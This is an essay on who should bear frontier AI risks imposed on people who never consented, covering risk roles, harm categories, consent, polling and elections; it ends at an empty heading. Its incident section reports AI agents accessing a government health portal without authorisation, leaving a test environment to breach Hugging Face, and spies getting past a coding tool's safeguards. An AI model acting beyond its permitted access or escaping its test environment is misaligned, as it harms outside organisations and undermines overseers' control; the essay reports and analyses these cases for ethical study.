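# Who should bear the risks of frontier AI that the people exposed never agreed to

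## Which risks from frontier AI fall on people who never agreed to them?

Frontier AI systems are the most capable AI systems at any given time. Most are built on a large general-purpose model that can write text and software, analyse documents and, increasingly, carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. A small number of companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, build these systems and sell access to them. They test each system and add safeguards before releasing it, but some risk remains, and part of it falls on people and businesses that never bought the product. These include a bank whose files a thief steals with a model's help, the bank's customers and, in the gravest scenarios, everyone alive.

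Whether anyone may leave those people exposed to such a danger is an old question, which philosophers have asked about reactors, railways and driverless cars. Two answers have serious defenders. The first is that people who carry a risk for somebody else's project must receive payment, either for the risk itself or for the harm if it occurs. The second is that nobody may hold an unchecked power to endanger others, however much they pay. Comparing these answers requires fairly exact terms and some facts about what has already happened, and to whom.

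### The terms

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) uses "frontier AI" to mean general-purpose systems that can perform a wide range of tasks. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) defines it more broadly, including agents and robots built on frontier models. It sets no threshold for size or computing power, so what counts as frontier AI changes as the technology does. The broader definition suits this question better because every incident described below involves agents, which are systems that use software tools to plan and carry out multi-step tasks with only occasional human oversight.

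Strictly, deployment is the release of a system to people outside the company that made it, but the word is also used more loosely. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a study of how outsiders could inspect AI companies, notes that a company may deploy a model only internally, for its own research, or supply it to others who deploy it. An internal system with an internet connection can still reach the rest of the world. But release is when a company decides, in effect, that the system is safe enough for strangers to use.

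A frontier model can meet its developer's safety criteria and still carry risk. Safety standards define a risk by the probability of a harm and its severity. Ziosi and colleagues describe the usual procedure, in which an organisation sets criteria for acceptable risk, identifies what could go wrong, estimates how likely and how bad each outcome is, compares the estimates with the criteria, and reduces the risks until they meet them. The residual risk is whatever remains once the developer has applied its safeguards and decided to release the model. General risk management also lets an organisation "treat" a risk by accepting it or transferring it to someone else, but Ziosi and colleagues exclude both from mitigation because neither reduces the harm. The residual risk of a frontier model involves both, since the developer accepts it and much of it falls on other people.

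Outsiders are people who face a system's risks without being its developers, customers or users, so they cannot avoid those risks by declining to buy. Whether someone is an outsider depends on the system. A person who pays for OpenAI's chatbot but never uses Anthropic's is an outsider to Anthropic's. A customer who cancels a subscription becomes an outsider too, and cancelling does little to protect them from dangers that come from what others do with the model.

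A risk-imposer is a party whose decision creates or raises a chance of harm to another, and a risk-bearer is the party who faces that chance. *Dominating Risk Impositions* (Maheshwari and Nyholm, 2022) uses both terms in discussing tests of driverless cars on public roads, where no law or procedure required anyone to consult the residents. The cars never hit most of those residents, who faced a pure risk, meaning a risk that somebody imposed and that never turned into harm. Pure risks leave little trace in the records. The World Internet Conference, for instance, defines an AI incident by its consequences, such as physical injury, property loss or an infringement of rights, so a near miss doesn't count as one.

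### Who decides, who benefits, who faces the risk

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson offers a useful way to analyze such decisions. *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (Hansson, 2018) begins by assigning each person concerned one or more of three roles: decision-maker, beneficiary and risk-exposed. The analyst then identifies ethically problematic combinations of roles, and only afterwards weighs the risks and benefits, both for individuals and in how they are distributed. A woman who climbs a mountain alone holds all three roles, and her climb raises few questions of justice. Problems arise when the roles are divided among different people.

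*Agent-Centred Nuclear Safety Principles for Small Modular Reactors* adopts, for nuclear power, seven questions from an earlier version of the model for assessing any such arrangement. The first is how far the people at risk themselves benefit from it. The second is whether the risks and benefits are distributed fairly, which is meant to keep people who already carry risks from having to take on more. Neither question needs a probability for an answer, which is an advantage with frontier AI because the probabilities are often unknown.

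Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025) apply the roles to AI and combine them with a classification by the philosopher Jonathan Wolff. One of their examples is a driverless taxi. The passenger benefits from the ride, faces its dangers and chose to get in, though the company decides how the car drives. A pedestrian on the same street is exposed to danger from the same software without having agreed to it. Wolff calls the pedestrian's position an externality, meaning that one party decides and benefits while another carries the risk. Douglas and colleagues point out that this arrangement creates moral hazard, since a company has less reason to avoid creating a danger it does not face.

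For a released frontier model the roles fall out roughly as follows.

| Party | Decides about the release? | Benefits? | Faces the risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Yes | Yes, through revenue | Partly, through lawsuits, lost reputation and regulation |
| Customer or user | No, only about using it | Yes | Yes, though not using it removes some of the risk |
| Outsider | No | Perhaps, indirectly | Yes |
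| Attacker who misuses the model | No, but decides about the attack | Yes | Little, beyond the chance of getting caught |
| Regulator | Sometimes, by permitting or forbidding | Not in that role | Not in that role |

The robotaxi is not a good guide to the attacker's row, because no criminal stands between the company and the victim when a robotaxi hits someone. When a thief uses a language model, the developer has chosen to release a system knowing that some people would try to misuse it, and the thief has picked the target. Under Hansson's roles, both can be decision-makers. The thief's guilt does not by itself remove the developer from that role, although how much of the responsibility shifts to the thief is open to argument.

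Economists would call the costs that frontier AI imposes on outsiders externalities. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of these externalities, argues that when firms release frontier models that make cyberattacks easier, the costs fall mainly on victims and institutions, and firms do not fully count those costs when they decide about release and access. The argument is about incentives, so it would hold even if every developer meant well.

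In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study (a structured survey of expert opinion), 272 participants rated how vulnerable seven kinds of actor are to AI risks, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). They judged users and "affected stakeholders", a group that includes members of the public, to be the most vulnerable. Developers typically got a median of 3 or 4 because of their exposure to liability, reputational damage and regulatory action, rather than the direct harms that fall on users and the public. Participants saw providers of computing power and data infrastructure as largely insulated from many of the risks.

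These are opinions about vulnerability, not a count of injuries. "Affected stakeholders" is also a broader group than outsiders, since it includes consumers and employees about whom an AI system makes decisions. Users top the list along with the public, so being a customer evidently does not make anyone safe. Unlike outsiders, customers have a say over their own exposure, but a limited one. Douglas and colleagues class the relation between developer and user as paternalistic where the user must accept the system as it is.

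If an AI system caused human extinction, the staff and shareholders of the company that built it would die too. The risk of extinction is not an externality in Wolff's sense, because the people who decide to take it and benefit from it also face it. But a few people still make a decision that exposes everyone.

### Three meanings of "bearing" a risk

"Who should bear the risk?" can mean who should be exposed to harm, who should pay if harm occurs, or who should answer for the decision to take the risk.

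The person exposed to a harm, the one who pays for it and the one who must answer for it are often different. When an insured house burns down, the insurer pays, but the homeowner still loses the house. Microsoft has promised to cover the legal costs of customers whose work with two of its AI products turns out to infringe copyright. Douglas and colleagues cite this as a case in which the developer takes on a risk for the benefit of others. The promise changes who pays, but it protects only customers, not the artist or programmer whose work a model may have copied. A regulator who approves a dangerous product may have to answer for the approval without being in danger or owing any money.

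Douglas and colleagues distinguish four parts of being responsible: obligation, accountability, blameworthiness and liability. An obligation is a duty to make something happen in future, such as a developer's duty to reduce a known danger. Accountability is the duty to explain why something happened. Blameworthiness means that others may rightly rebuke the person, and liability is the duty to compensate. A developer can be accountable without being to blame if it could not reasonably have known what would happen, was not free to act otherwise, or did nothing wrong. For Douglas and colleagues, moral liability depends on blame, though legal liability can work differently.

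None of these duties can fall on the software. Douglas and colleagues assume, as most people do for now, that an AI system can cause an event but has no moral agency, so the humans who built or used it still have the duty to explain the event. A company that reports that its model did something unintended has described a cause but still owes an explanation.

To "bear" a risk can mean to pay for the harm, to answer for the decision that created the risk, or to be exposed to it. Compensation settles who pays, and giving people power over a decision changes who must answer for it and to whom. Neither directly changes who is exposed, because a person who has been compensated or given a vote is still at risk until somebody changes the system or stops the release.

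### Repairable losses, mass casualties, and harm to everyone

How much payment or control can achieve depends on what might go wrong, which the usual technical measure of risk obscures. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many disciplines now use "risk" to mean an expectation value, the probability of a bad event multiplied by a measure of its severity. This usage entered risk analysis with an American study of reactor safety in 1975. If severity is measured in deaths, the risk is the expected number of deaths.

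Take three imaginary releases. One is certain to kill one person. Another has one chance in a million of killing a million people. The last has one chance in eight billion of killing all eight billion people on Earth. The expected toll is the same each time:

1 × 1 = 1/1,000,000 × 1,000,000 = 1/8,000,000,000 × 8,000,000,000 = 1 death.

Yet in the first case, a family can bring a claim against a company that still exists. In the second, a claim for a million deaths would probably exceed the company's assets. In the third, nobody is left to claim or pay. An analysis of who should bear a risk has to distinguish these cases, so it helps to sort the risks to outsiders by what remains possible afterwards.

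Limited losses are those that money, work or time can largely repair, such as a fraud, a few days without a computer system, or the bill for an investigation. The repair is not always complete, because nobody can make stolen private data secret again. Still, the victims survive, they are few enough to identify in principle, and the institutions around them keep working.

Mass-casualty events, such as a biological attack planned with a model's help or the sabotage of a power grid in winter, kill or injure a great many people at once. Survivors, courts and governments would remain to hold a company to account and pay the bereaved some compensation, but they could not restore the dead. Because these risks are correlated, harming many people at once or none, insurers cannot easily spread the losses as they do the cost of car accidents.

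Irreversible harm to everyone covers human extinction and any permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. No unaffected party would be left to compensate anyone.

The World Internet Conference groups the two graver kinds of risk under one heading, "Catastrophic and Existential Risks", which covers major consequences that are widespread, hard to reverse and potentially a threat to humanity's survival. That grouping is reasonable for planning safeguards. It is too coarse for questions of payment and accountability, because after a terrible epidemic there would still be a treasury to pay and a court to hold someone accountable, while after extinction there would be neither.

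The evidence for the three kinds is very uneven. The incidents on record so far are all limited losses. According to the World Internet Conference, misuse and crime, false information and failures in critical systems have already done tangible harm, while the conditions that could trigger a catastrophe are still not understood well enough. The conference also describes slow effects on employment and education. These do not fit neatly into one kind, because each person's loss may be limited and repairable, yet so many people may suffer it that repair becomes a task for a whole state.

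### What outsiders have been told

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that spies used Claude Code, the company's commercially available AI programming tool, to target roughly thirty organisations around the world. The targets were large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic noticed the suspicious activity in mid-September 2025 and has high confidence that the spies belonged to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. They succeeded in a small number of cases and took private data. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work.

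Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned accounts, worked with the authorities and "notified affected entities as appropriate". It told the public on 13 November, about two months after discovering the campaign. The announcement names no victims and mentions notifying only organisations, so anyone whose details were in the stolen files depended on the organisation to tell them. Still, Anthropic disclosed the campaign fairly promptly when it could have kept quiet, and its account is the only detailed one from the party best placed to see what happened. But outsiders have to take its figures on trust, including the thirty targets, the "small number" of successful intrusions and the 80 to 90 percent of the work done by AI.

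The Australian case went more slowly. Early on 19 June 2026, local time, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending accessed non-public parts of a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and messages that a minister tabled in parliament in November. OpenAI's security staff had documented the incident by 12 August, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September, 83 days after the access, the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public.

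Nobody there noticed the email for almost 36 hours. The agency confirmed on 15 September that the portal had a vulnerability, but the Prime Minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials did not learn of it until nine days after the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the matter public on 24 September, Australian time. The Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that he complained of OpenAI's delay and said the investigation would also examine why the government's own systems failed to detect the breach. Both complaints seem fair, since OpenAI took four weeks to send a message about something it had already written up, and the government then took another two weeks to tell its citizens.

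The harm was small. The portal serves researchers who need aggregate figures, and OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had reached patient records. The deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Services Australia suffered a loss, but only in staff time and repairs. For patients, the episode was at most a pure risk, and probably a slight one, given what the portal held. The political effects were out of proportion to the damage. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes government plans for a dedicated AI regulator and significant penalties.

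In July 2026, after the Medicare access but before its discovery, OpenAI agents left a testing environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, as the technology news site CTech reports. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely attackers four days later, according to the chronology in its August 2026 technical report. OpenAI then invited two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to examine what had happened. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI set the terms of that review and limited it to roughly the week of the breach.

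Fortune describes another episode, in which OpenAI agents had been writing pages on a German wiki and moderators began deleting the pages in June. OpenAI acknowledged the episode only after a news report. The company conceded that its disclosure practices "need to expand" and said the industry had no clear standard for reporting unintended behaviour in training, evaluation or deployment, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*. Independent evidence supports the claim about the missing standard. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries, using data up to the end of August 2026, and found that fewer than 30 percent had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

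Only the espionage campaign came from a released product. Anthropic had applied its safeguards to Claude Code, sold it and monitored its use, but hostile customers still got past the safeguards, which makes the campaign a residual risk in the strict sense. The agent in the Medicare case was internal and ran without the safeguards usual in public models, and the Hugging Face breach arose from testing, so neither is evidence of how well the safeguards on a released model work.

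These two cases still seem to matter no less to outsiders. Services Australia could not have protected itself by declining to buy, because the agent that entered its portal was not for sale. No customers were benefiting from that agent yet either, so Hansson's roles were even more separate than they are after a release. The two cases are best read as evidence about how much control a developer has over its systems and how soon it tells the people affected, which are issues related to deployment but distinct from it.

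### What developers say remains

Developers do not claim to have removed the danger. In its full report on the espionage campaign, Anthropic calls its measures against misuse "generally effective" but says that criminals and other malicious actors continually look for ways around them. In its announcement, Anthropic says it expects attacks of this sort to become more effective and many more attackers to adopt the techniques. It also thinks that groups with less experience and money can now potentially mount large-scale attacks. Anthropic can observe only the use of its own models, but it believes the pattern probably holds for frontier models in general.

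OpenAI's statements after the Australian breach concern a different danger, in which systems act against their maker's wishes with no criminal involved. "Our models took actions we did not intend," the company told reporters. The two companies thus acknowledge that outsiders face risks both from people who misuse a model and from the model's own unintended behaviour. Neither company gave a probability for either risk in these statements.

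A company has little to gain from exaggerating its own failures, which is a reason to believe such admissions. But it does benefit if people conclude that everyone now needs AI for defence, and Anthropic draws that conclusion in the same announcement, as its reason for continuing to release models at all. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that company statements may draw on deep inside knowledge but lack the credibility of statements from parties without a conflict of interest. Ziosi and colleagues find that many developers publish system cards, which set out a model's intended uses and limitations, but that the practice is uneven and most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

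In its announcement, Anthropic also recommends that security teams at other organizations experiment with AI for detecting threats, assessing vulnerabilities and responding to incidents. The advice is probably sound, but a hospital or ministry that follows it will spend its own money to guard against a risk it had no part in creating.

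## Why can consent not settle the matter?

A patient's consent allows a surgeon to make an incision that would otherwise be an assault. Similarly, if outsiders had consented to bear the residual risk of frontier AI, there would be much less to argue about. Nobody has asked them, but perhaps somebody could, or perhaps something they have already done amounts to consent.

Informed consent came to dominate clinical practice during the twentieth century, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, displacing a tradition in which patients trusted the doctor to know best. In medical research, the Nuremberg Code, a response to Nazi experiments on human beings, declared the subject's voluntary consent "absolutely essential". Consent is valid only if the patient understands the proposal, is competent to decide and is free from coercion and manipulation. The patient can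 also refuse, which stops only that patient's operation.

### One refusal among eight billion people

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) describes a taxi driver who reaches a drawbridge as it starts to rise. The driver asks the three family members in the back whether to try to jump it, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. The sensible passenger declines. Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, deciding whether to release GPT-5, which was still unreleased when the paper was written. The driver asked the passengers, whereas Altman had asked few, or perhaps none, of the eight billion people whose lives Häggström believes are at stake. Nobody has a reliable probability for an AI catastrophe, and the stakes are far higher than in the taxi. Häggström thinks both differences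 strengthen the duty of restraint.

Häggström takes it as a premise that advanced AI could kill everyone, which others dispute. The argument for asking people before exposing them to risk doesn't depend on that premise, since a bank's customers never agreed to a higher risk of fraud either. But the taxi example makes asking look easier than it is, because the passengers are customers, all three are within earshot, and refusing delays the trip by only five minutes. An outsider is more like someone in a boat under the bridge, and a frontier model puts billions of people in that position.

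Häggström doubts that the medical model can be extended that far, and draws on a dilemma that Hansson posed about large engineering projects. If a developer needs consent from everyone a release would endanger, a single refusal stops the release, and among billions of people somebody will always refuse. The same rule would have stopped the railways and most of the other technology that made societies rich. If the developer instead informs everyone, listens to the objections and goes ahead anyway, Hansson thinks it is wrong to call this informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

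A threshold doesn't resolve the dilemma. If 5 percent of the population could veto a release by refusing, a dissenting 4 percent would still face the risk against their will.

One could instead limit the individual veto to the gravest risks, such as extinction. This is more attractive because it would not block projects like railways. But refusing a technology also harms people if it would have saved their lives. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Häggström discusses, would accept up to a 2 percent chance that AI wipes out humanity, partly because he hopes that AI will protect people from other threats to their survival. If everyone had a veto, one objector could deprive Aaronson of that protection without his consent. A defender of the veto can reply that withholding a benefit is not as bad as creating a danger, and many people would agree. But that reply depends on a moral distinction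 between the two, so consent alone no longer decides the case.

Hansson has two further objections, and both apply to AI. The first is that nobody can list the affected people precisely enough to ask them. When Anthropic released Claude Code, for example, no one could have named the organisations that spies would later use it to target. The second is that a request for consent presents people with a finished proposal, when they may want to help shape the alternatives, such as a later release or narrower access. This is one reason some people favour bodies that let the public take part earlier. Hansson does think informed consent can suit a company's dealings with individual customers and employees, but outsiders are neither customers nor employees.

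Häggström considers geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate to counter global warming, the nearest precedent. Wong, in *Consenting to Geoengineering*, examines what it would mean to ask the world's permission to spread sulphate particles in the atmosphere. Some of the people affected do not exist yet. The rest could not opt out, so it is unclear in what sense their agreement would be voluntary. It is also unclear how anyone could adequately inform them when the science is deeply uncertain.

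Frontier AI has the same problem with information, because experts disagree widely about the risk. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a study of existential risk and economic growth, includes a scenario associated with the AI researcher Yann LeCun in which the chance of catastrophe is at most 0.01 percent. Häggström judges the current risk to be well into double digits. Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade at more than 10 percent, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. A patient whose doctors disagreed by a factor of a thousand about the danger of an operation could hardly give informed consent to it. Developers could at least say how much risk they are willing to impose, but they don't always. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one company's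 safety framework for having no explicit risk tolerance, and recommends that it state a maximum for each kind of danger, ideally as a probability and a severity.

Wong warns against concluding too quickly that a project is illegitimate because the people affected did not directly decide on it. That conclusion assumes that only explicit consent counts, which believers in participatory democracy accept more readily than others do. The warning is fair, and we should consider several weaker kinds of consent.

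### Consent by taking part

People often agree to things without saying so, as a diner who orders a meal agrees to pay for it. Perhaps someone who uses AI, or who lives contentedly in a society that relies on it, has accepted its dangers in the same way.

Using a product can count as consent only if the person knows that use counts as acceptance and has some reasonable way to decline. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026 and found that 49 percent used AI chatbots, up from 33 percent two years earlier. So even if all use counted as consent, about half the adults in the country where most of the leading developers are based would not have consented this way.

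Even people who use frontier AI probably haven't consented to all its risks. A person who asks a chatbot for a recipe accepts some risk of a bad recipe. It is much harder to show that she has also accepted the risk that a stranger will use the same model, or a rival company's, to hack her hospital. Closing her account would not protect her from that stranger, so keeping it open doesn't seem to count as consent to that risk.

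The argument that people consent by living in a society that uses AI has the same problem on a larger scale. They could decline only by leaving, and there is nowhere to go if anyone can reach a model over the internet. In Hansson's example, a man who needs money and takes a job in a mine has agreed to work there, but not to the circumstances that left him with no better choice. An office worker whose employer adopts AI is in much the same position, and a farmer in a country with no AI industry has not even had the miner's choice.

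### Consent inferred from other choices

An analyst could look at the risks people already take elsewhere, rather than at what they do with AI. People fly, drive and accept dangerous jobs for higher wages. If they tolerate that much danger, perhaps they have in effect tolerated any technology that is no more dangerous.

According to Wong, this inference only works if two technologies are similarly risky by some objective measure, and if people's values stay stable over time and carry over from one part of life to another, such as from the market to politics. Each of these assumptions is doubtful, and the comparison is weakest where probabilities are unknown. Wong also objects on political grounds that if consent can be inferred from data, the experts who interpret the data end up deciding for everybody else.

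In the case of AI, the method might not even give the answer that developers would want. The University of Queensland (2026) surveyed 933 Australians, of whom 94 percent expected AI systems to meet or exceed the safety standards of commercial aviation. Flying carries about a 1-in-30-million risk of death per flight, and kills about 150 people a year. The researchers say that expert assessments put the risk from AI at least 4,000 times higher. Applied to the annual death toll, that multiple gives

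150 × 4,000 = 600,000 deaths a year.

Nothing like this has happened, so the figure makes sense only as an average that includes some chance of an enormous disaster. It rests on forecasts, and experts' forecasts differ widely. Still, if boarding an aeroplane shows how much danger a person accepts, then on these numbers AI far exceeds that level. Using motorcycling as the benchmark would suggest that people tolerate much more danger. The conclusion therefore depends mostly on the choice of benchmark, which the people at risk do not make.

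Economists can model preferences directly instead of using the benchmark. *The Economics of p(doom)* asks what probability of catastrophe a benevolent social planner would tolerate in return for faster growth, and how much the planner would pay to eliminate the risk. The answers might be useful to a government, but the planner is imaginary, and the real people whose welfare the planner adds up have not agreed to bear the risk.

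### What people would agree to

Surgeons operate on unconscious accident victims because they assume the victims would agree if they could. Political philosophers in the tradition of John Rawls take this idea much further, holding that a rule is legitimate if rational people would accept it under fair conditions, even if no real person ever has. Wong notes that one can also ask what people would accept given actual inequalities of power and wealth, rather than under ideal conditions.

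Hypothetical consent is the easiest kind to obtain, since nobody has to be asked. An old objection, which Wong traces to the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, is that people never actually made the agreement, so it is unclear why it should bind them. A defender can answer that the fairness of the imagined conditions justifies the result, but then the imagined agreement adds little to the justification.

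People may also disagree about which imagined conditions to accept. Wong doubts they would agree in the case of geoengineering, because changing the planet's climate affects people's whole idea of a good life, and reasonable people disagree about that. AI seems at least as divisive. Häggström expects the companies' plans, even if they succeed, to upend the labour market and transform every part of society. A patient with a fatal illness might accept a 2 percent chance of general catastrophe for a faster cure, while a healthy parent of small children might refuse, and neither would be irrational. A theory based on what "the rational person" would accept has to favour one of their answers.

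The unconscious patient is a special case because the operation is for her own benefit and she can't answer. People outside frontier AI development can answer, and they often stand to gain less than the developer does.

### What people say when pollsters ask

Most of the recent polling is American. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports results from the Associated Press and the research centre NORC. The Straits Times carries a poll by Reuters and Ipsos, and Pew Research Center (2026) ran another survey in June.

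| Poll | Respondents | Subject | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, 22–28 June 2026 (Pew Research Center) | 3,488 US adults | Feelings about the increased use of AI in daily life | 52% more concerned than excited, 9% more excited, 37% equally both |
| Reuters/Ipsos, four days to 20 September 2026 (The Straits Times) | 1,277 US adults, online | Which matters more for the US | 73% developing AI safely and responsibly, 23% staying ahead of the world |
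| The same poll | The same | Slowing down AI development | 55% a good thing, 13% a bad thing, the rest unsure or no answer |
| AP-NORC, published October 2026 (Los Angeles Times) | US adults | Speed of AI development | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| The same poll | The same | Government ensuring that AI stays under human control | About 80% "extremely" or "very" important |

None of these questions includes a probability, so the answers show that most Americans are uneasy about AI but not how much risk they would accept, or for what benefit. The Australian survey comes closer to measuring this because it uses aviation as a standard, but people can expect a product to be safe without having decided what they would give up to make it safe.

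Poll results also depend on how the question is worded. When Reuters and Ipsos made people choose between safety and staying ahead, three times as many chose safety. In the same week, YouGov interviewed 2,051 American adults for CBS News, with a margin of error of 2.5 points. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most of them thought that the United States must develop AI faster than China. They wanted AI development to slow down, but very few wanted to stop it altogether. A person can consistently hold all of these views, but quoting only one of the polls can make the public look far more frightened or far more ambitious than it is.

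The evidence that people want more control is fairly strong. *Pew research americans want ai out of their personal lives* describes a Pew survey in which 61 percent wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives, and 57 percent thought they had little or none. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota who expects self-driving trucks to threaten his job, told the Associated Press, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." The Pew question concerns daily use, which is narrower than the release of dangerous models, but most respondents to the Reuters/Ipsos poll also wanted federal officials to have a major role in setting safety standards. They may not expect officials to do this well. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that in Pew's February survey, 67 percent distrusted the government to regulate AI and 59 percent distrusted the companies.

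Even enthusiastic answers to a poll would not amount to consent. Respondents are expressing an opinion, and nobody tells them that a "yes" will permit a company to endanger them.

### Consent through elections

Unlike polls, votes authorise decisions. Häggström abandons the medical model but argues that AI companies still need "democratically legitimate collective consent" from the population at large. That would require election campaigns centred on AI risk and voters who understand it. Häggström saw neither condition met in August 2025.

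The American midterm elections of November 2026 came somewhat closer. By September, 69 percent of respondents to the Reuters/Ipsos poll said they had followed news of AI companies calling for a slowdown. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports from exit polls that AI data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most important issue. Large majorities opposed having one in their community, and most voters thought AI does more harm than good. Some candidates made data centres a central issue in their campaigns.

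But the voters were mostly deciding whether and where data centres could be built. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) describes local measures on data centres as the closest AI came to being directly on the ballot. Measures to restrict them usually passed, and ranged from outright bans to zoning rules; 21 of the successful ones were in Ohio. A town that votes against a data centre avoids the noise and the demand for electricity, but models running elsewhere can still reach it over the internet. Cato, which opposes a national ban on data centres, points to Google's planned $15 billion expansion in Malaysia.

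The parties also did not offer voters a clear choice about the risk itself. In the AP-NORC poll, few Americans thought either major party had an advantage in handling AI. Someone who disliked data centres and voted for a Democrat because of the cost of living did not thereby accept or refuse the residual risk of the next model.

A local veto can work when the danger is tied to one place. Swedish law, for example, lets municipalities veto a repository for spent nuclear fuel on their territory. A resident may still be outvoted, but the people nearest the waste get to vote on it. The risks of a frontier model are not tied to a place. Australians had no vote on the company whose agent entered their Medicare portal, and they will have none on its next release. Their parliament can regulate what is sold in Australia and fine companies for what they do there, but it cannot decide what a company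 in California trains or tests. People in poorer countries have even less say, because their governments have less leverage over American firms. The United States has about 4 percent of the world's population, so even a well-run American election would leave out nearly all of the people exposed.

Wong discusses a proposal for this kind of problem by the geoengineering researchers Morrow, Kopp and Oppenheimer. Instead of individual consent, they would require decisions by legitimate political institutions that represent all affected people and respect their moral rights. This standard is reasonable and more achievable than getting consent from eight billion people. Frontier AI does not meet it, because no institution that represents everyone at risk decides whether models are released.

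### Why a majority cannot consent for the rest

Suppose that public opinion reversed, and 73 percent of humanity voted in a fair and well-informed referendum to accept the risk of a new model. A developer who went ahead would have a much stronger justification than any developer has today, but the other 27 percent would still not have consented.

In the taxi, two passengers might want to jump the bridge while the third refuses. The two have consented to risk their own lives, but they cannot consent for the third, and that would still be true if they numbered six billion. Consent lets a person waive only her own claims, which is why a patient's relatives normally cannot waive her right to refuse surgery while she is awake and competent.

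Majorities decide many things that losing voters must live with, including speed limits and taxes. Those voters are bound because they had an equal vote, the majority has to respect certain rights, and they can try to reverse the decision at the next election, not because they agreed to it. Where these conditions hold, a majority can have the authority to impose some risks on people who voted against them. Several of the conditions are doubtful for frontier AI, since foreigners have no vote and no later election can undo an extinction. A single vote would also not cover later releases, each of which adds to the total risk.

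Because it is practically impossible to ask everyone, some philosophers have looked for a substitute for consent. Robert Nozick thought that payment could sometimes replace it where agreement would cost too much to obtain. But if a developer owes outsiders payment for imposing a risk, then imposing it must have done something to them, even in years when nothing goes wrong.

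## Is a person wronged by a risk that never turns into harm?

Suppose a company releases a model that could help criminals shut down a hospital's computers. Nobody uses it that way, and after a year the company replaces it with a safer one. The hospital's patients faced a pure risk, meaning one that never turned into harm, and few of them ever heard of it. If a pure risk wrongs nobody, the company owes the patients nothing, and outsiders have no claim on a developer until something goes wrong. If it does wrong them, they have had a claim since the day of the release, even though no harm followed.

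Whether exposing people to a risk harms them matters for more than money. Bowen (2022), in *‘But You Could Have Hurt Me!’*, points out that philosophers already use harm to decide when the state may restrict what people do, how strong a person's rights are, and how much force someone may use in self-defence. If exposing people to a risk harmed them, philosophers could answer all three questions for risky acts in the same way. If it doesn't, anyone who objects to a risky act that turned out well needs another reason.

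Philosophers usually test their answers on two examples, reckless driving and Russian roulette. In Rowe's *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, Beth drives home drunk, swerving now and then, and narrowly misses Adam on the pavement. Adam never notices her. In Bowen's version of Russian roulette, a woman goes into her housemate's room at night, points a revolver at her while she sleeps and pulls the trigger. The gun doesn't fire, and the shooter never plays again. If the sleeper never finds out, she feels no fear and her life goes on as it would have otherwise.

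Nearly everyone agrees that Beth and the shooter acted wrongly, but far fewer agree about why. The roulette case is almost too easy to judge, because the shooter has no purpose that could justify any risk, while Beth at least wanted to get home. A frontier model has useful purposes, so its developer is closer to a driver than to the shooter, and perhaps closer to a sober driver than to Beth.

### Is the risk itself a harm?

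The simplest explanation is that risk is a harm in its own right. Claire Finkelstein defends this "Risk Harm" thesis in *Is risk a harm?* (2003). People prefer not to be at risk, so endangering them frustrates that preference and leaves them worse off, even if no injury follows. In *Risk and Rights* (2012), Steigleder finds some truth in this. If an airline lets a plane take off with a defect that could stop an engine, it makes sense to say that every passenger is already worse off.

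But Steigleder also reports an objection by Stephen Perry, based on the fact that people talk about risk because they don't know enough. Suppose a toxin in a factory will make ill the quarter of workers who have a bodily trait that nobody can yet detect. A worker without the trait was never going to fall ill. The 25 percent risk is correct for the group, but it is hard to say what the toxin did to that worker. Perry later conceded that not every case works this way, since a toxin might weaken everyone and later events might determine who falls ill.

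The appeal to preferences is also flawed, because people often want things out of ignorance. A man may want a slice of cherry pie because he doesn't know that he has become allergic to cherries. Asking instead what people would want if they knew everything creates another problem, because a sleeper who knew everything would know that the gun was not going to fire and would have nothing to object to. Bowen thinks this problem can be avoided, because a person can know all the odds beforehand without knowing the outcome. Even so, Bowen concludes that risk is never harmful, or is harmful only in a small range of cases.

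Maheshwari (2021) rejects the claim that being at risk is in itself a loss of well-being, and distinguishes it from the claim that risk harms people through its effects, such as distress. The second claim is true but covers few cases. It does not cover the sleeper or Adam, because neither felt anything. So if the shooter and Beth wronged them, the wrong must be something other than either kind of harm.

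### Control, due care and safe options

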